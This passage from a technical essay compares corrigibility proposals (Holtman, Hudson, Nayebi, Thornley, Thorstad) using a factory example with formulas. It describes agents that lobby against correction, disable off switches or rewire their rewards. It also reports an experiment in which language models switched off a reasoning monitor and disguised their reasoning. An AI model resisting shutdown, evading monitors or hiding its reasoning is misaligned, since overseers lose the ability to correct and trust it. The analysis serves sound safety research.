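Evolution strategies get the most reward by behaving well in the test and badly outside it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa get the least because the supervisor keeps catching them. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably the best of the four, since they make the loophole obvious to the supervisor. Imitating a base agent that ignores oversight has the same advantage of keeping the agent's faults visible.

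In the first test, every algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The evidence on the off switch is weaker for Virtual Sarsa, whose individual runs fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, probably because of a fixed learning rate. The researchers also simplified both grid worlds. For example, they changed the off-switch world so that interruptions no longer depended on the agent's history, according to the appendix of *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*.

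The whisky test shows the same defect that led the ignorant agent to wreck its reward function. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions will ignore both a supervisor's interruption and its own drunkenness. Q-learning could pass both tests if the designers treated drunkenness as part of the environment, by recording the action the agent meant to take instead of the random one that followed. But they would then have to decide in advance which changes the agent should learn from. The method also fails when, as in the loophole test, the supervisor's intervention depends on what the policy would do in other states as well as on the action it selects in the current one.

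## How much less than exact agreement would do?

Holtman's D5 fails if the modified agent and its base agent act differently in even one state. Orseau and Armstrong's earlier requirement is weaker, because their learning agents only have to approach the standard in the long run. Newer proposals weaken the requirement in other ways, by comparing rewards up to the first request for a change, ranking the task below a set of safety goals, or doing without a base agent.

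### Equal reward until the first request

Rubi Hudson published *Corrigibility Transformation* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Hudson treats corrigibility as a property of a goal, which consists of a reward function and a discount factor. The goal is part of the world, and people can replace it by sending a request through a channel they have designated. Now imagine a second world in which these requests arrive as before but leave the goal in place. The goal is corrigible if, in every state, the same actions are optimal in both worlds. (In the full definition, the goal may survive requests in any chosen set of states, and the optimal actions must match for every such set.)

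Suppose the button in the car factory replaces R_N with R_S in the agent's core. One step before the press, lobbying is worth 117 to an R_N agent and building petrol cars is worth 110. If the press left R_N in place, building would be worth 200 and lobbying 198. The replacement changes the best action from building to lobbying, so R_N is not corrigible.

Hudson's transformation makes such a goal corrigible in four steps. The agent first becomes short-sighted: it maximises only the reward for its next action, which now equals everything it could have expected under the old goal after taking that action. This alone would preserve its taste for lobbying, because the lobbying is now rewarded directly. The designers therefore let the agent refuse any request at no cost, which makes lobbying against requests pointless. They then reward every action as if the agent had refused, whether it did or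 not. Finally, they add a small bonus, δ, for accepting. The new reward is

R_C(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse),

R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ.

Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the expected discounted base reward if the agent takes action a in state s, refuses any request, and keeps pursuing the base goal. The table shows our figures for the factory one step before a press, with δ = 1.

| Action | Value under the old goal | New reward |
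|---|---|---|
| Build petrol cars, refuse | 200 | 200 |
| Build petrol cars, accept | 110 | 201 |
| Lobby for a later press, refuse | 198 | 198 |
| Lobby for a later press, accept | 198 | 199 |

The transformed agent builds petrol cars and accepts the request.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, up to the first request, the transformed agent can expect the same base reward as the untransformed one. The proof assumes that an action affects the rest of the world in the same way whichever goal the agent has, a condition much like Holtman's C3. It also assumes that the base goal does not reward the agent for having one goal rather than another. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal would earn more base reward in a world where the goal survived every request.

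The proof shows that the two agents not only earn equal reward but also take the same ordinary actions with the same probabilities, so their histories up to the first request follow the same distribution. Hudson claims this only for one of the transformed agent's optimal policies, because the agents might break ties differently. Holtman avoided that problem with a fixed rule for ties. The theorem does not cover base reward after the first request. It also compares the transformed agent with a base agent that can refuse requests without penalty; without that power, the untransformed agent would lobby.

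The transformed agent maximises in the unchanged-goal sense. Its prediction Q starts from the core as it really is but assumes that the agent will choose all later actions according to the base goal, as in Holtman's DD5. It would therefore stay in the factory if it faced a gate that opens only to a core holding R_N.

It also shares some weaknesses with Holtman's agents. If disabling the button added a tenth of a car, the agent would disable it, since 200.2 is more than 200. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from blocking requests when it would lose no utility by doing so, and advises designers to ensure that it would lose at least a little by disrupting the channel. Refusing must also have no consequences. In Holtman's second toy world, people attack a factory that ignores their upload, so an agent that predicts the results of refusing would take the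 attack into account. On the earlier figures, it would value building at 134.4 and lobbying at 139, so it would lobby. Its goal would still pass Hudson's test, because lobbying would be best whether or not the goal survived the upload.

For subagents, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that are not corrigible. This assumes a known list of the actions that create them. Holtman had found it hard to define a subagent, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

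### Hudson's criticism of Holtman, and the experiments

*Corrigibility Transformation* is only partly right in its criticism that Holtman's balancing term requires a model that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. In the 2020 paper that Hudson cites, the container is outside the world, but the uploaded payload is part of the state. The criticism doesn't apply to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which Hudson doesn't cite, because that paper puts the whole reward function inside the world.

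Hudson's method has a clearer advantage in training. A neural network can learn to estimate Q from experience, whereas Holtman's agent calculates its correction from a model of two hypothetical futures. The network needs examples of what happens when the agent refuses requests, so Hudson suggests that early in training the agent should sometimes refuse even when it has chosen to accept.

Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent has to cross a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. It can refuse the signal or detour to a button that disables the tile. Some versions have a second tile whose signals the agent is supposed to disable. With only the designated tile active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 92 per cent of 64 runs and never pressed the button. Ordinary agents accepted in 8 per cent. Rewarding shutdown four times as much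 as reaching the goal raised this only to 9 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button in 80 per cent of runs.

The second grid world comes closer to testing imitation. The agent earns a reward for any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Hudson compared each agent's choices with those of a policy trained without such requests, and the transformed agents diverged least. They accepted a request in 95 to 98 per cent of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was, and almost never refused one. Agents with a large reward for accepting did almost as well, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger a request.

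A third experiment used three language models and 64 coding problems that nobody can solve honestly. Hudson told the models to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to almost none. But the prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop to 1 per cent may show little more than that the models followed an instruction.

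### A task that comes last

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates the fifth requirement as behaving, in the absence of shutdown, like "a normal maximizer" of U_N, which is close to the imitation reading. Nayebi's later definition of corrigibility over many steps has a weaker requirement, that the agent maximise its task utility subject to the safety requirements.

Nayebi's reason for separating the task from safety is the proposition that no single reward function can meet all five requirements. It concerns decision problems with three features:

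- The agent can switch itself off, after which it earns 0 forever.
- The agent can rewire its rewards, after which every later reward is a constant r̄, more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but earn the agent a positive reward.

The proof in the 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has one step for each feature. An agent doesn't switch itself off if it can expect more than 0 from carrying on. Rewiring is worth r̄ / (1 − γ), which is more than the agent could earn any other way. In the factory, r̄ would be above 40, so rewiring would be worth more than 400, compared with 200 for petrol cars. If a state worth r̄/2 per step can be reached only through the catastrophic states, the best plan goes through a catastrophe.

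The first step doesn't show resistance to correction. The model contains no person who presses a button, and the third requirement is that an agent not switch itself off unasked. The third step shows that a bad reward function can lead to disaster, which is why people want a button. The remaining step, the rewiring, doesn't arise for Holtman's agent. His R is also a single reward function, but the agent has no reason to rewire it because the agent scores the future by its present goal.

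Nayebi's alternative has five objectives. The setting is a game with one round, in which an assistant can act at once and thereby disable its off switch, ask a human and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The objectives are:

1. *Deference.* The assistant gets 1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves.
2. *Access to the switch.* It loses reward for any change in the probability that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
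3. *Truthfulness.* It gets 1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution.* It loses reward for changing a set of other measures, such as whether people could still bring about a shutdown.
5. *Task.* It gets the ordinary task utility, which lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. If c is the size of the smallest possible caution penalty, the weights must also satisfy

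α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅,

α₄ > 2B·α₅ / c.

With B = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 would work. Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant then waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and incurs no caution penalty. It maximises the task utility only among the remaining choices.

Nayebi's combined reward is still a weighted sum, so the proposition about single reward functions seems to apply to it too. The one-round game avoids the problem because there are no later rewards to rewire. Over many steps, the assistant maximises the discounted sum of the combined reward, and by the proposition's reasoning it would rewire that reward if it could. The workshop version adds a caution penalty for changing the assistant's values, but a bounded penalty cannot deter the assistant from rewiring if the permanent gain is large enough.

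Nayebi's assistant, whose task comes last among its objectives, maximises the base utility U_N only over the actions that its other objectives allow. In the one-round game, the safety objectives already determine the assistant's move, so the task utility affects only which true and harmless message it sends, and has no effect if just one message has the lowest impact. The base agent would act whenever acting had the higher utility. The assistant therefore doesn't imitate the base agent, and it doesn't choose the best available action by U_N in the real-future, no-press or unchanged-goal sense.

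In the factory, suppose that asking for approval uses up one petrol car per step. An agent that always asks earns 18 a step, or 180 in total, while the base agent earns 200. The gap would be larger if the agent also rejected a better assembly line because of the line's effect on the caution measures. In return, the agent wouldn't disable the button for any number of cars, because the task utility is bounded and has the smallest weight. Holtman's and Hudson's agents don't have this protection.

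### How much error the ranking tolerates

Nayebi also bounds the probability that an imperfect assistant fails, meaning that it doesn't wait, lies or incurs a caution penalty. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned utility of any history, and ε_ctrl the most utility that the assistant's policy loses compared with the best one. In the one-round game,

P(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

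where the margins Δ measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three conditions. For the weights above, the margins are 58, 58 and 2, so the second factor is about 0.53. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 2.7 per cent.

The abstract states this guarantee in terms of each objective's mean-squared error, but the theorem has a stricter requirement, which limits the error in every possible history. A network can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare situation, perhaps one in which someone needs to use the switch.

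The bound for many steps is more restrictive still. Each margin must exceed

2γ / (1 − γ) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B·α₅).

The third margin is less than α₄, while the bracket is more than four times α₄. So by our calculation, no choice of weights can meet the condition unless γ is below 1/9. The factory's discount factor is 0.9, which is above this limit. In the 2025 version, Nayebi notes that raising the first weight isn't enough for discount factors of one half or more, and suggests clipping the rewards. The bound also grows with the number of steps, because it divides the error in each later step by another factor of γ.

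The 2025 version called the framework "implementable" and proposed ways to measure each objective in existing language models. The 2026 workshop version instead says the results are not a turn-key solution for such models.

### Competence without a base agent

Elliott Thornley asks that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. These requirements don't use a base agent as the standard, so the agent has no particular action to match.

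Thornley's theorem about the button applies to an agent that prefers either the future with a press or the one without. He proposes removing that preference. As Thorstad describes the proposal, the agent may prefer one history to another only if the two have the same length. Its preferences are then incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent rates two futures as equally good, so adding one car to either makes the agent prefer that one. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't rank a six-step history against a seven-step one, even when one of them has an extra car added.

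Suppose the button now switches the factory off, and one act of lobbying would probably keep it running for seven steps instead of six. Without discounting, an ordinary agent scores six steps of petrol cars at 120 and seven steps with one act of lobbying at 138, so it lobbies. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each number of steps the factory might run.

| Length of history | No lobbying | One act of lobbying |
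|---|---|---|
| Six steps | 120 | 118 |
| Seven steps | 140 | 138 |

Lobbying loses 2 at either length, so the agent doesn't lobby. The argument works only if tampering causes a loss. If disabling the button added a tenth of a car, and people might still switch the factory off afterwards, the agent would gain at both lengths, so it would disable the button.

Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in grid worlds to behave in this way. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest if the agent brings about every possible history length equally often. To measure usefulness, they divided the coins the agent collected by the most it could have collected in a history of that length, and averaged the result. Their agents came close to the best possible score on both.

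Thorstad objects that an agent can have a perfect usefulness score and still do poorly. Suppose an agent can choose between a short history that offers one coin and a long one that offers 99. An agent that always chooses the long history collects 99 coins, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50. Both have a usefulness of 1, yet the gap between their coin totals can grow without limit. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax", and compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail.

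The objection is right that the design makes the agent less useful, and Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. But some of that loss is intended, because an agent that always takes the longer history when it contains more coins has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The loss is harder to justify if the design also makes the agent careless about accidents that would end its history. Holtman's base agent ignores the button but still looks after the factory. Whether Thornley's agent also looks after the factory depends on whether a wrecked factory counts as the end of a history or as a history with few cars in it.

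Hudson instead objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. An agent told to stop, with a one-in-a-million chance of carrying on, might still order parts for the following year. The 2015 correction term has a similar fault, since it makes an agent plan for the rare power cut that stops people from pressing the button.

### Requirements for some circumstances only

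Thorstad keeps the standard of competence but weakens the shutdown requirements. In certain circumstances C, his agent must shut down when asked and must not try to prevent such requests. He refers to requests rather than a button. He also drops the ban on causing requests, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if it is about to cause a catastrophe.

For arguments about existential risk, he takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He offers this definition for testing those arguments, without a theorem or design. It requires much less than exact agreement. The factory agent that lobbies step after step meets both requirements, because petrol cars don't cause an existential catastrophe. The requirements would also be hard to test, since designers can't safely put an agent in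 C. And the agent may not know that it is in C, because a mistaken goal or model of the world could be making its actions catastrophic.

Thorstad's main reason for optimism is that a request changes what an agent wants. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is likewise evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences has a further reason to comply. This makes the agent more likely to obey a request, but does less to stop it from avoiding one. A dog that always drops things when told to may still learn to eat them out of earshot. Thorstad's second requirement forbids such evasion, but wanting to comply once asked is not enough to prevent it.

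The case for dropping the ban on causing requests is stronger. Earlier we supposed that the factory's own records would reveal the drawbacks of petrol cars. Publishing those records would make the button press happen sooner, which the 2015 ban, read strictly, might forbid. But without any ban, an agent could also do damage to get people to switch it off, as Soares and colleagues feared. Keeping the ban but allowing an exception for telling people the truth would be a narrower and safer change.

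### Agreement until the core is lost

The last proposal keeps the base agent and the comparison of actions. Holtman's theorems require certainty that the core will survive, but no real machine's core is certain to survive. He suggests counting two agents as equivalent until one of them loses its reward function. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* lists modelling agent equivalence as an open problem, and Holtman's two later papers of 2020 leave reward function preservation out of their mathematics. Hudson's theorem has a similar form, but it compares agents only until the first request, rather than until the core is lost.

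The suggestion deals with what happens after the loss. It doesn't deal with an agent that sees the loss coming, like the one that began to lobby before the Cat had made its offer. The factory shows how much this matters. Suppose a press is due after the current step. During that step, whatever the agent does, there is a probability q that an accident replaces its core with one that builds petrol cars forever and never lobbies. The modified agent, with Holtman's original correction term, values that outcome at −100 if the press comes next, as calculated earlier, and at −70 if the press comes one step later. With the core intact, its future is worth 200 either way. Its options are therefore

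building petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 · [(1 − q) · 200 − q · 100] = 200 − 270q,

lobbying for a later press: 18 + 0.9 · [(1 − q) · 200 − q · 70] = 198 − 243q.

Lobbying is better if 27q is more than 2, which means q is above about 7.4 per cent. The base agent never lobbies, because it doesn't mind the accident: its successor would go on building petrol cars. Above about 7.4 per cent, then, the two agents act differently while both cores are still intact, so even the weaker equivalence fails.

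If the risk is below 7.4 per cent, the two agents take the same action until the accident happens, so certainty is not always necessary. The limit depends on how much better the base agent's best action is than its next best. Here the difference is 2. If lobbying meant giving up a hundredth of a car, worth 0.02, a risk of less than 0.1 per cent would make the modified agent lobby.
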